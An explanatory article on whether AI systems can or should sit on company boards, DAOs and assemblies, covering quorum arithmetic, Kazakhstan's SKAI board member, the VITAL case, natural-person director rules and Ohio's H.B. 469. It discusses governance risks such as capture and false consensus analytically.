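# Should AI systems be members of boards, DAOs and assemblies?

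## What membership of a decision body involves

A decision body is a group that settles questions by voting, such as a company's board of directors, a parliament or the general meeting of a club. Members have nearly always been human, but in recent years some organisations have given places to AI systems. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund elected one, named SKAI, to its board, and the United Arab Emirates gave one an advisory place in its cabinet. An online organisation let AI agents vote with millions of delegated tokens. "Member" can mean anything from a program whose reports the directors read to a participant whose vote decides the outcome.

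### Presence, voice, vote and duties

A full member's presence counts towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The member has a vote and a voice, which is the right to speak in debate and propose motions. The member also has duties, and shareholders, a court or the body itself can hold the member to account for them.

Members of a decision body can usually attend, speak and vote. Purdue Extension's *Robert's Rules of Order Cheat Sheet*, a summary of the manual that many American societies use to run their meetings, gives all members an equal right to attend, make motions, speak, nominate, vote and hold office. But rules can separate these rights. For example, a private college may put the governor of its state on its board by virtue of the office. According to the *Frequently asked questions* of Robert's Rules of Order, the governor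 may then debate and vote like any other member, but does not count towards the quorum, presumably so that a busy outsider cannot stall the college by staying away.

Membership imposes duties as well as granting powers. *7 duties of a company director* (2019), a guide from Companies House, the British company registrar, includes a duty of independent judgement. Directors must form their own informed view of the company's affairs. They may not avoid a decision by relying on the judgement of an expert or another director, or simply carry out a large shareholder's orders.

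A director who fails in such duties can be removed or disqualified. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove a director with or without cause. In Britain, according to the government's guidance on *Company director disqualification*, a disqualified director needs a court's permission to run a company again, and may also lose the right to sit on the board of a charity or school or to work as a solicitor or accountant. These sanctions deter people because they have a livelihood and a reputation to lose. An AI system normally has neither, so an organisation that gives it a seat still has to decide who is accountable for its vote.

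### What a quorum does

A quorum is meant to stop an unrepresentative group from acting in the name of the whole organisation, according to Purdue Extension. The Delaware Court of Chancery dealt with an extreme example in a dispute between the company Applied Energetics and Farley, the only director left on its three-seat board. Farley had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. He could not validly do either alone, because the company's bylaws required a majority of the three seats for a quorum.

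Absence and abstention can change a result even when nobody changes their mind. Under Delaware's default rules, a board of seven needs a majority of all its directors, or four, for a quorum, and a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it.

Suppose four of a board's seven directors attend a meeting, and three vote for a motion and one against. The motion passes, so three of the seven have decided for the company. Cal Corporate Law's *The case of the insufficient majority* uses the same figures for California, and adds that those three could not set up a board committee, because that requires a majority of all seven directors.

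If one of the three supporters abstains, two directors vote for the motion and one against. The motion fails because a majority of the four people present is three. In a club that counts only the votes cast, the same two-to-one vote would carry the motion. Under Robert's Rules of Order, an abstention has no effect when the rule requires a majority of votes cast, but works like a "no" when it requires a majority of those present.

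In the final case, all three supporters stand firm and the one opponent stays at home. The three directors present can decide nothing because they fall short of a quorum. The opponent's absence therefore blocks a motion that would have passed by three votes to one had they attended. The company could prevent this by lowering its quorum to three, the minimum for this board under Delaware law, which requires at least one third of the directors.

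If the fourth participant in that room is an AI system, the validity of the meeting depends on whether the AI counts toward the quorum. In Delaware it does not, because the statute requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). People might notice a mistaken count only later, and under Robert's Rules of Order, clear and convincing proof that a meeting had no quorum can undo business it has already done.

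### Boards, assemblies and DAOs

A company board is a small group that manages the company's affairs or directs those who do. Each director has one vote unless the company's charter gives some directors more or fewer. The shareholders choose the directors, who owe duties to the company.

In a deliberative assembly, such as a parliament or the general meeting of a society, members meet, discuss a question and decide it on behalf of a larger membership. Members have equal votes and are free to vote as they judge best after hearing one another. Assemblies are therefore wary of proxy voting, in which an absent member authorises someone else to vote in their place. Robert's Rules of Order bars it from ordinary assemblies unless the law or the bylaws provide for it, on the ground that it is incompatible with the essential character of such a body.

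A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its funds and rules in programs on a blockchain and changes them by vote. A blockchain is a shared record that no single party runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a record that a group of computers keeps by agreeing on its current state, and that can also execute programs. Votes in a DAO usually come with tokens, which people can buy and sell, so someone with 10,000 tokens has 10,000 votes. A quorum is then a minimum amount of voting power rather than a minimum number of people present.

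Most token holders have little time for governance, so many DAOs let them delegate their voting power to another participant. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes this as a transfer of the governance right without the monetary right, which the holder keeps. Unlike a proxy at a meeting, who stands in for a particular absent person, a delegate can pool the votes of thousands of holders and cast them as one block.

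Delegates often hold very large blocks of votes. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) collected data on 54 DAOs in October 2026 for *Systematizing DAO Governance*. Among the 52 with figures for individual delegates, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of delegated voting power, and the ten largest held about 98%. They also calculated how many of a DAO's largest delegates it takes to reach a quorum. In about two thirds of the 38 DAOs where they could do this, the largest delegate was enough. These figures are based on delegate records, and one person may control several. A delegate who can meet the quorum alone cannot necessarily pass a proposal, since others may vote against it. Even so, an AI agent that attracted enough delegation could supply both a DAO's quorum and a large part of its vote without being elected.

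### The roles an AI system can have

The most limited role for an AI system is as a tool. Directors consult it as they would a spreadsheet or an outside report, and still make the decision themselves. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on information from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Because the list consists of records and people, software output most naturally falls under it when one of those people presents it.

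Wolf (2019), in *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers*, explains that investors often negotiate a right to send an observer to a company's board. The observer typically attends meetings, receives the papers and joins the discussion, but does not vote. In a case Wolf describes, an American federal appeals court ruled that observers did not share directors' liability for misstatements made before a company went public. The majority reasoned that observers had no vote, shareholders could not vote them out, and they owed shareholders no duty of loyalty. A dissenting judge thought the observers were enough like directors to share their liability, because the company had itself admitted that they might "significantly influence" the board. The same disagreement could arise over an AI system that has no vote but whose advice a board nearly always follows.

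An advisory member has the title of member and may speak but not vote. An AI proxy votes or speaks for a particular person, using that person's right rather than one of its own. A voting member, the fullest form of membership, has a seat and a vote in its own name.

| Role | Counts towards quorum | Voice | Vote | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | Only through the people who use it | No | Stay with the people who use it |
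| Observer | No | Yes | No | Mostly whatever a contract lays down |
| Advisory member | No | Yes | No | Depend on the terms of appointment |
| AI proxy | Only on behalf of the person it represents, if the rules allow | Where the rules allow | Casts that person's vote | Stay with that person |
| Voting member | Yes | Yes | Yes, its own | Yes, which for an AI raises the problem of enforcement |

### Agents and copies

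Most of the systems in the more recent cases are built on language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from vast amounts of text. An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions with little or no human input at each step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a memory and a web browser, and a user gives it a goal in ordinary language. In a DAO, the agent might read a proposal, compare it with its instructions and submit a vote.

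One model can run many agents at once. They may have different names and instructions, but the same underlying model produces all their judgements, which makes the rule of one member, one vote hard to apply. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen running instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. It suggests looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but concedes that these are difficult to detect from outside, because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. An operator can also create instances for a single task and delete them afterwards, so one AI member could quickly become many, which cannot happen with a human member.

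### VITAL, the first "AI board member"

On 13 May 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invested in biotechnology, said it had formally acknowledged a program called VITAL as an equal member of its board (Governance Intelligence, *Appointing AI to your board*, 2014). A British company, Aging Analytics, had developed VITAL, which is short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences. According to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, VITAL would be the sixth member and would vote on investments like the other five. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* called the appointment probably an attempt to attract media attention.

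Three years later the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, described a more modest role. "We treat it as a member of our board with observer status," he said in a news article that the technology company Appier reproduces as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He added that the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without VITAL's corroboration. On that account, VITAL had no vote but had something close to a veto over investments. The human directors could still reject a company it recommended, and they could presumably withdraw the agreement that gave it the veto.

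Kaminskiy also said that VITAL weighed more than 50 parameters of a biotechnology company, and that the firm had found such data predicted failure much better than success. He believed that without VITAL the firm would have invested in "overhyped projects" and gone out of business. But he had promoted the appointment himself, and there is no comparison to show how the firm would have done without the program.

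### Reasons and worries

The oldest argument for AI membership, which VITAL illustrates, is that a program can review more companies, contracts or proposals than any director has time for. But a program without a vote can supply the same knowledge, so the argument supports giving it a vote only if human members would ignore good advice or lack the time to take it in.

Time and attention are scarcest in DAOs. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, cite research that found average participation of 6.3% in DAO votes, with the top tenth of voters controlling 76.2% of voting power. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a proposal nearly took money from the treasury of a DAO called Indexed Finance because so few members were paying attention. A prominent member raised the alarm, and others voted it down at the last minute.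 *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) proposes AI agents as a remedy, since an agent could watch for relevant proposals and vote on its user's stated preferences, even on a Sunday night or during the summer holidays.

Supporters also argue that an AI system would have no personal interest in the outcome. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a member with a private financial stake in a motion should not vote on it but cannot be forced to abstain. In DAOs, Xia and colleagues cite research finding that people who managed proposals earned abnormal returns of 9.5% around the time a proposal appeared, a pattern that suggests insider trading. An AI system has no salary or family business to protect, but the company that trains or operates it may well have interests in the outcome.

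Those interests raise the worry of capture, in which a party gains control that a body's rules were not meant to give it. Xia and colleagues warn that if AI agents gather enough votes, results may reflect the preferences of a few model operators. A DAO could in principle cap the share of voting power that AI agents hold, but Xia and colleagues know of none that does. A cap would require a reliable way to tell AI voters from human ones and a defence against Sybil attacks, in which one party gains extra votes by posing as many separate participants. Outsiders are also a danger. *Slaying the Dragon* notes that malicious actors could game an agent even when it shares its user's aims perfectly.

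Another worry is that AI members may agree with one another and still be wrong. People trust a conclusion more when several advisers reach it, because they assume that the advisers would not all make the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the failure of this assumption "false consensus". It cites a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model have even more in common than the different models in that test. Discussion can make the problem worse, since agents tend to move towards whatever the others appear to believe. Ten AI votes may therefore carry much less information than ten independent ones.

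Human oversight, meaning people's practical ability to understand, question and overturn an AI system's decisions, may also weaken as they use the system. *Slaying the Dragon* predicts that users who trust their agents too much will lose track of changes in the organisation and the wider economy. They might then know too little to overrule an agent well when they want to.

There may also be nobody to hold responsible. Xia and colleagues give the example of an agent whose vote helps to approve a faulty software upgrade that loses the members' money. The model's developer, the agent's operator and the DAO could each blame the others. A company board could make a human director answerable for whatever the AI recommends, but a director who routinely adopts those recommendations may already be breaching the duty of independent judgement that Companies House describes.

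## Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund: an AI elected to the board

Samruk-Kazyna is the holding company through which Kazakhstan's government owns its large state enterprises, including the power grid operator and the national uranium producer. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) puts its assets at $96 billion. The government is the fund's only shareholder and chooses its directors. The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. On 26 September 2025 the government elected an AI program called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board.

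Outsiders can check many of Samruk-Kazyna's statements about SKAI because the fund reports to a stock exchange, publishes an annual report and operates under two statutes. The Hong Kong firm that gave VITAL a board seat in 2014 was largely free to describe the program's role as it liked.

### From election to first meeting

On 25 September the government removed Kanat Sharlapayev, an economic aide to the president, from the board. This left six directors, according to KASE's stock exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). The government elected SKAI the next day.

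On 2 October the fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at Digital Bridge, a technology forum in Astana. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights and as a "new tool" for better corporate governance. Nurlan Zhakupov, then head of the fund's management, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together".

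Bektenov chaired SKAI's first board meeting on 17 October. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the directors reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year and questioned management about its projects. Bektenov raised the fund's instructions to buy more from Kazakh producers, and SKAI reported that such purchases had reached 721 billion tenge, 75% more than in the same months of 2024, under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. SKAI also forecast that the fund would far exceed its procurement plan for the year, partly because of a locomotive purchase.

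A finance department could have supplied the same information, and one of the published figures looks wrong. The fund reports 414 contracts with 516 producers for 2024, which would mean fewer contracts than producers. The government's account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), repeats the numbers. Any mistake could have come from SKAI, its data or a press officer. Neither account mentions a vote by SKAI or anyone else.

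### What SKAI runs on and how it votes

SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's group, and the fund says no data leaves the country. It draws on laws and internal rules, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's archive.

The fund has said both that it "uploaded" the board's records and that SKAI "has undergone appropriate training". Training changes the model itself, so old decisions can shape its answers in ways that are hard to trace. If SKAI instead searches stored documents when it receives a question, its operators can more easily check which passages it used. In both cases, it draws mainly on the board's past and may repeat the board's habits, including bad ones.

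Much less is public about how SKAI votes. The fund's annual report gives SKAI's attendance but not its votes. Kazakhstan's general company law, *On joint stock companies* (2003), gives each director one vote. The minutes of in-person meetings must show how each director voted on each question, and any director can ask to see them. So if SKAI votes at such meetings, the fund should have a record of its votes.

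The fund also says that SKAI can make decisions on each agenda item. This leaves open who words the question, who chooses the documents, and what happens if the answer is unclear or changes when someone asks again. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told the Central Asian news agency Fergana that people will set SKAI's prompts. He expects the wording of those prompts to remain "a kind of corporate quasi–state secret".

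### How the fund counts its AI member

Stock exchange notices show that SKAI counts towards the size of the board. After Sharlapayev's removal there were six human directors, and Yerbolat Dossayev became the seventh on 20 December 2025. But KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) gives a total of "eight people", so the eighth must be SKAI.

Later notices continue the same count. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) puts the board at seven after the government removed Dossayev in March. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) puts it back at eight after the government elected Nurlan Baibazarov, another presidential aide, in April.

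The documents differ on what kind of director SKAI is. The fund called it independent in *First in the Region*. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov's (2025) analysis for the law firm Unicase, reports that the fund's filing with the exchange did too. The company law requires an independent director to have no affiliation with the company and not to be subordinate to its officials or those of its affiliates. SKAI would have difficulty meeting these requirements because it runs on a subsidiary's computer and depends on the fund for its data.

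By December the fund was counting its board members differently. Its notice of Dossayev's election gives eight members, four of them independent (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025). *Board of Directors*, a chapter of the fund's 2025 sustainability report, gives the same totals and names the four independent members, all of them human. The chapter lists SKAI simply as a member, as does the *Board of Directors* page on the fund's website.

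The change left the board above the legal minimum of 30% independent directors, because four of the eight directors were independent. With SKAI as a fifth independent director, the share would have been 62.5%, slightly above the 60% maximum recommended by the fund's governance code.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the 2025 annual report, treats SKAI partly as a member and partly as a tool. Separate tables record SKAI's election and attendance, but the directors' biographies cover only the seven men. The chapter also says that the board used AI for processing information, analysing data and "the preparation of recommendations to support decision‑making". In the sustainability report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes SKAI as a platform in use "in the work of the Board of Directors" since September 2025, which would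 also fit a program without a board seat.

The name SKAI refers both to the board member and to a family of assistants for procurement, finance, investment, legal work and other fields, according to an appendix on digitalisation in Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*. The fund plans to combine these assistants into one. It already runs more than 35 AI agents and plans to extend them to its portfolio companies, with a target of AI support for up to 70% of decisions within two years. If the assistants share a model with the board member, SKAI could vote on papers prepared by its own copies and might miss their mistakes.

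### Whether a program can be a director in Kazakhstan

When the government elected SKAI, Article 54(1) of the company law allowed only an individual to be a director. Ospanov translates the term as "natural person". A program is not a natural person, so the election was valid only if some other rule overrode Article 54(1).

Samruk-Kazyna also has its own statute, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012). Under Article 2(3), the company law applies to the fund unless the statute provides otherwise. When the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders questioned SKAI's appointment, the fund relied on Article 8(1), under which the board consists of a chairman and members elected by the sole shareholder.

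Ospanov replies that Article 8(1) specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible. If the article replaced the eligibility rules in Kazakhstan's ordinary company law, the government could presumably elect another company as a director, which those rules do not allow. The requirement for independent directors would also be in doubt, because it too refers to persons.

The fund's own sustainability report supports Ospanov's reading. It says the criteria for choosing the fund's directors follow the company law. The fund can hardly rely on that law for its selection criteria while setting aside its most basic requirement.

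In practice, too, the fund's rules assume that directors are people. Directors are chosen partly for their education, management experience and business reputation. They serve for up to three years and can serve another term after a satisfactory performance review. They must declare conflicts of interest and do not vote on matters where they have one. SKAI runs on Kazakhtelecom's computer, so if the board considered a decision affecting that company, someone else would have to decide whether SKAI had a conflict and declare it.

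### Who could challenge a decision

Ospanov is concerned that SKAI's participation might expose the board's later decisions to challenge, though he does not dispute its election. The board sets the terms of the fund's bonds and approves purchases and sales of stakes of 10% or more in other companies, so investors could lose money if a court overturned a decision.

Article 58 lets directors and shareholders challenge board decisions in court. A director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can sue if the board broke the procedures in the company law or the charter. A shareholder can sue if the decision breaks the law or the charter and harms the rights and legitimate interests of the company or the shareholder.

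The state owns all the fund's shares, so the only shareholder that could bring a challenge is the government that elected SKAI, and the directors also owe their seats to the government. Lenders and minority shareholders in the fund's subsidiaries have more reason to object, but they are neither shareholders nor directors of the fund. A challenge under Article 58 therefore seems unlikely unless the directors fall out with one another or a new government wants to undo an old decision. SKAI missed one meeting in 2025, which would entitle it to challenge the decisions taken there if a program could go to court.

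Ospanov still advises investors to protect themselves. Those who make deals with the fund's group could ask for a written promise to compensate them, including for lost profit, if a court invalidates a decision because of SKAI's part in it. Buyers of the group's securities could ask the fund and the authorities to confirm that decisions involving SKAI are lawful.

### Who signs SKAI's ballot

According to Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, the board held 21 meetings in 2025, five in person and 16 by absentee ballot, in which directors send in their votes without gathering. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. At least one of those six must have been by absentee ballot, since the board met in person only five times all year.

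Ospanov asks how that could work. Someone might sign the ballot for SKAI, or the fund might not count SKAI towards the quorum. He notes that people have to upload the documents, configure SKAI's participation and sign any absentee ballot on its behalf. A court might regard this as delegation, and Article 54(1) forbids directors from transferring their functions to anyone else.

The law invalidates unsigned absentee ballots at a meeting of shareholders. For directors, Article 58 leaves the procedure to the company's charter and internal rules, and requires only that the ballots received on time form a quorum. So the fund could perhaps accept an electronic answer directly from SKAI, though a person would still have to give it the papers and ask it the question.

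Whether this amounts to delegation depends on how much that person decides. A clerk who copies down the answer to a fixed question decides nothing, but an operator who chooses the documents, words the question or reruns the system after an unwelcome answer helps decide the vote. That operator would hold part of a director's power without having been elected or having taken on a director's duties.

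The corporate secretary would be an obvious choice to operate SKAI, because that office already draws up the agenda and notifies the directors of meetings. But the board appoints the secretary and sets the salary, so SKAI's vote would pass through an employee who depends on the other directors. If the fund's technical staff ran the system, they would answer to the management the board is supposed to supervise. The fund could reduce both problems by deciding in advance what question and documents SKAI receives, and by keeping every answer for all the directors to inspect.

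### The quorum with and without SKAI

The company law lets the charter set the quorum, but requires at least half of the directors. If the fund's charter uses that minimum, the board needs four of its eight members, counting SKAI. SKAI and three humans would then be enough for the board to make decisions.

Suppose a court holds that SKAI was never a director. At least half of the board's seven members must take part in a meeting, which means four directors. Only the three humans would count, so the meeting would be void even if they had agreed on everything.

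The same meeting would have been valid in the autumn of 2025, when the board consisted of six humans and SKAI. Even without counting SKAI, three of the six humans would have been half the board, which is enough.

| Period | Human directors | Total with SKAI | SKAI and three humans, if SKAI counts | The same meeting, if SKAI does not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September to 19 December 2025 | 6 | 7 | 4 of 7: quorum | 3 of 6: quorum |
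| 20 December 2025 to 24 March 2026 | 7 | 8 | 4 of 8: quorum | 3 of 7: no quorum |
| 25 March to 23 April 2026 | 6 | 7 | 4 of 7: quorum | 3 of 6: quorum |
| From 24 April 2026 | 7 | 8 | 4 of 8: quorum | 3 of 7: no quorum |

A technical failure could cause the opposite problem on the smaller board. If SKAI counts as a member but is out of service, a meeting of three humans has only three of the seven members and cannot act. The same three would have been a quorum if the government had never elected SKAI.

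No meeting in 2025 came close to these cases. Five of the human directors took part in all 21 meetings, which is enough for a quorum whether or not SKAI is counted, even if the charter requires a majority instead of half. The danger is that someone will count SKAI to reach a quorum at a future meeting with poor attendance.

SKAI's presence can also affect the result of a vote. The board decides by a simple majority of the directors attending, unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. If six humans split three to three, SKAI's vote decides the result. If all seven humans attend, SKAI's presence raises the required majority from four votes to five, even if SKAI doesn't vote.

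The four independent directors could outvote the other three humans on a board of seven, but SKAI's seat makes eight, so they now need a fifth vote. If SKAI voted with the other three, the vote would be tied. The law allows a charter to give the deciding vote to the chairman, who is the prime minister. The government hardly needs SKAI to control the fund, since it can already replace any director. But on a board whose members came from competing shareholders, an extra AI seat could shift control to whoever operated the system.

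### The change of law in 2026

In January 2026 Kazakhstan amended the fund's statute, adding a second sentence to Article 8(1) that requires the board to use an AI system in its activities. The system must be "local", a category from the country's AI legislation. The main AI law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dates from November 2025, after SKAI's election.

The sentence is missing from the version of Article 8(1) that Ospanov quoted in December 2025. The only later amendment listed for the article is law No. 256-VIII of 9 January 2026, which was to take effect six months after publication. A new Digital Code has the same date and, according to Astana Hub (2026), was due to come into force on 10 July. The new sentence probably took effect around then.

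The amendment gives the fund a firm legal basis for using SKAI in the boardroom, but it does little to support SKAI's membership of the board. The preceding sentence of the law still describes a board of elected members, and the added sentence refers to a system that the board uses. Parliament could have written that an AI system may be a member, or exempted the fund from the rule about natural persons, but it did neither. The fund could meet the new requirement by consulting SKAI before each decision and having only the human members vote.

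A supporter of SKAI's membership could answer that lawmakers knew about the appointment and chose to require AI on this board instead of forbidding it. That suggests they approved of the experiment, but it does not show that they meant to change who may be a director. The new wording also does not answer Ospanov's questions about ballots and delegation.

### Reform or publicity

IT specialists who spoke to Fergana dismissed the appointment as "a publicity stunt", although one thought a system with well-organised data could produce useful results. Polovinko saw it as an attempt to please the president by combining reform of the fund with the president's enthusiasm for digital technology. He also suggested it might be a nod to Albania's AI minister. He stressed that SKAI has a single vote and that people would still make the decisions.

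The way SKAI was presented supports this view. The fund introduced it to the president at a technology forum two weeks before its first board meeting. Euronews (2025) reported the presentation alongside Kazakhstan's aim of becoming a fully digital economy within three years. Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, describes SKAI as a smiling young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns, who appears on a screen before an otherwise all-male board. The president has told state-owned companies to raise the share of women in their governing bodies to 30%.

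Since the launch event, the fund has recorded SKAI's attendance and kept it on the list of directors, and the exchange's totals include SKAI. Even if the appointment began as publicity, it may have legal consequences, because a court would consider who took part in a decision, not why the government elected them.

There is little evidence so far that SKAI has improved the board's work. The fund promised more transparency and better governance, but it has published no example of a decision that SKAI changed or a risk that SKAI identified first. On 1 December 2026 the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek to head the fund's management. Kemelova reports that Tokayev complained the same day of bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors at Samruk-Kazyna, and gave the government one month to prepare reforms.

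## Laws on who may be a director, and bills that exclude AI

Many jurisdictions, including Kazakhstan, Delaware and most other American states, allow only human beings to be directors. Britain requires each company to have at least one human director, and some jurisdictions allow boards made up entirely of companies. Lawmakers generally wrote these rules to settle whether one company could sit on another's board. Since 2022, several American states have also passed or considered measures that name AI.

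### Natural persons on the board

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so a seat given to an AI system is legally vacant, but it may still affect the quorum. In the Applied Energetics dispute, the bylaws based the quorum on the total number of seats, including empty ones.

Suppose a company with such a bylaw has seven seats, and its shareholders "elect" an AI system to the seventh. Four human directors attend a meeting with the AI, and those four are enough for a quorum. Two of them and the AI vote for a loan, and the other two vote against it. The minutes show the loan passing three to two, but legally the vote was a tie and the motion failed. If only three humans had attended with the AI, the board could not have acted.

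A human director cannot send an AI system as a substitute either. Delaware's statute lets shareholders vote by proxy but gives directors no such right, and the state's courts have long refused to let directors vote that way. Shareholders are entitled to the judgement of the person they elected. A director may consult an AI system during a meeting and follow its advice, but must vote personally.

This is harder to police when a board acts without meeting, which Delaware allows if every director consents in writing or electronically. A director could let an AI agent read the papers and send the consent, and the other directors would have no easy way to tell.

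The natural-person rule applies to directors, but not to everyone who runs a business. Delaware's provision on corporate officers, such as the chief executive, has no similar wording. The state's limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible kind of company, can have other companies as managers.

Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person and sets a minimum age of 16. Other companies can fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, but a decade later the government had not brought it into force.

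British law also protects outsiders who deal with a company whose director turns out to have been improperly appointed, by treating the director's acts as valid. But the rule refers to the acts of a "person", and in *Morris v Kanssen* (1946) the House of Lords held that an earlier version did not cover someone whom nobody had appointed. The rule would therefore probably not cover an AI system's vote.

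### Sitting on a board through a company

Where companies can be directors, an AI system could in practice control a director's vote without being a director itself. The owner of a small company could instruct it to vote as the AI recommends, and another company could then appoint that small company to its board. The small company would hold the seat and the vote, and would owe a director's duties.

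Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. This ensures that a human is answerable as a director, but an AI system could still control the board. If a company has one human director and two corporate directors that both follow the same AI system, the AI's choice wins every contested vote by two to one. Under the standard articles that many private companies use, the quorum for a directors' meeting is normally two, so the corporate directors could meet without the human, provided they gave notice.

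In France, a company that sits on the board of a public limited company must name a human as its permanent representative, who has the same duties and liabilities as a director in their own right. An AI could still tell the representative how to vote, but the representative would risk their own money and reputation by following its instructions.

British law can also impose a director's duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. If a board routinely followed an AI system and one person controlled the system's instructions, a court might treat that person as a shadow director. The rule would be harder to apply if the board used a general-purpose model whose developer knew nothing about the company.

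### Why the law wants a human being

Directors can be made to pay for their decisions. In Delaware, directors who negligently or wilfully approve an unlawful dividend are jointly liable for the money. A director who disagreed can avoid liability by having the dissent recorded in the minutes. An AI system could also record a dissent, but if it voted in favour and had no money of its own, the human directors would have to pay its share.

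Disqualifying a program would achieve little. A court could order a company to stop using it, but the operator could install it at another company under a different name. Shareholders also need to know whose judgement they are getting, but an operator can change an AI system's model or instructions after its election, and it may then decide quite differently.

These reasons do not all favour human directors over companies. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, two American law professors, argued in *Boards-R-Us* (2014) that companies should be free to hire a firm to serve as their board. A firm can have more money than an individual director and a reputation to protect across many clients. On that argument, a well-funded firm could supply an AI system as a director and pay for the system's mistakes. But the system's owner could put it in a company with almost no money, which would leave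 shareholders worse off than with a human director.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

The most detailed American proposal to bar AI from holding office in a company is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced on 23 September 2025. Claggett wants to stop people and businesses from escaping responsibility by blaming a machine, and Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) says the bill aims to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it".

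The bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving, including systems that follow fixed rules. This definition covers software much older than language models. The bill defines a "person" as a human being or an entity with legal personhood under Ohio law, but excludes AI systems. An LLC that follows an AI's instructions would still be a person, because the LLC is not itself an AI system.

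Section 1357.02 of the bill declares AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and denies them any form of legal personhood. Section 1357.05 bars them from owning property, including digital assets, and attributes whatever they generate or manage to the person responsible for them. Any DAO tokens an AI agent held would therefore legally belong to someone else.

Under Ohio's clause 1357.04, no one may appoint an AI system as an officer, director or manager, or to any "similar role", in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity. Any such appointment is "void and has no legal effect". The clause would have voided SKAI's election to the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund if the fund had been subject to it.

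For directors of ordinary corporations, the clause would largely repeat the rule in other states' company laws that directors must be natural persons. It would matter more for chief executives, partnerships and LLCs, where existing rules are looser. It would probably have less effect on companies incorporated elsewhere that do business in Ohio, because American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs.

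The phrase "similar role" would cause most of the disputes. An AI system that only prepares reports is a tool and seems to be allowed. An AI observer with no vote is probably allowed too, but VITAL, the investment program in Hong Kong, reportedly had observer status and something close to a veto, which a court could reasonably treat as similar to a director's role. The clause does not mention shareholders or their proxies, so an AI that voted somebody's shares at a general meeting would not obviously break it.

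The liability clauses follow from the ban. An AI system cannot bear liability (1357.08), so under 1357.06 the owner or user who "directed or employed" it is responsible for any direct or indirect harm it causes, including harm from its recommendations. The clause does not require the owner or user to have been careless. Developers and manufacturers are liable only when a defect in the design, construction or instructions causes the harm.

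This division is not entirely clear, because the bill defines an "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. A victim could argue that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI owns the models it creates, and is therefore liable even without a defect. Presumably Claggett did not intend that, because it would make the separate rule for developers almost pointless.

Owners must also supervise any AI system whose outputs could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and failure to do so "may constitute negligence" (1357.07). If a board let an AI system decide an investment and no director examined the reasons, the company would have difficulty showing proper supervision. Under section 1357.09, developers, manufacturers and owners must prioritize safety mechanisms. Under 1357.10, they cannot reduce their liability merely by labelling a system "aligned" or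 "ethically trained".

A parent company is normally not liable for the debts of a company it owns. Section 1357.11 of the bill keeps this protection unless the victim shows that someone deliberately underfunded an AI-related company to avoid paying damages, that someone used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself from liability. Section 1357.12 requires owners or developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

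H.B. 469 defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office.

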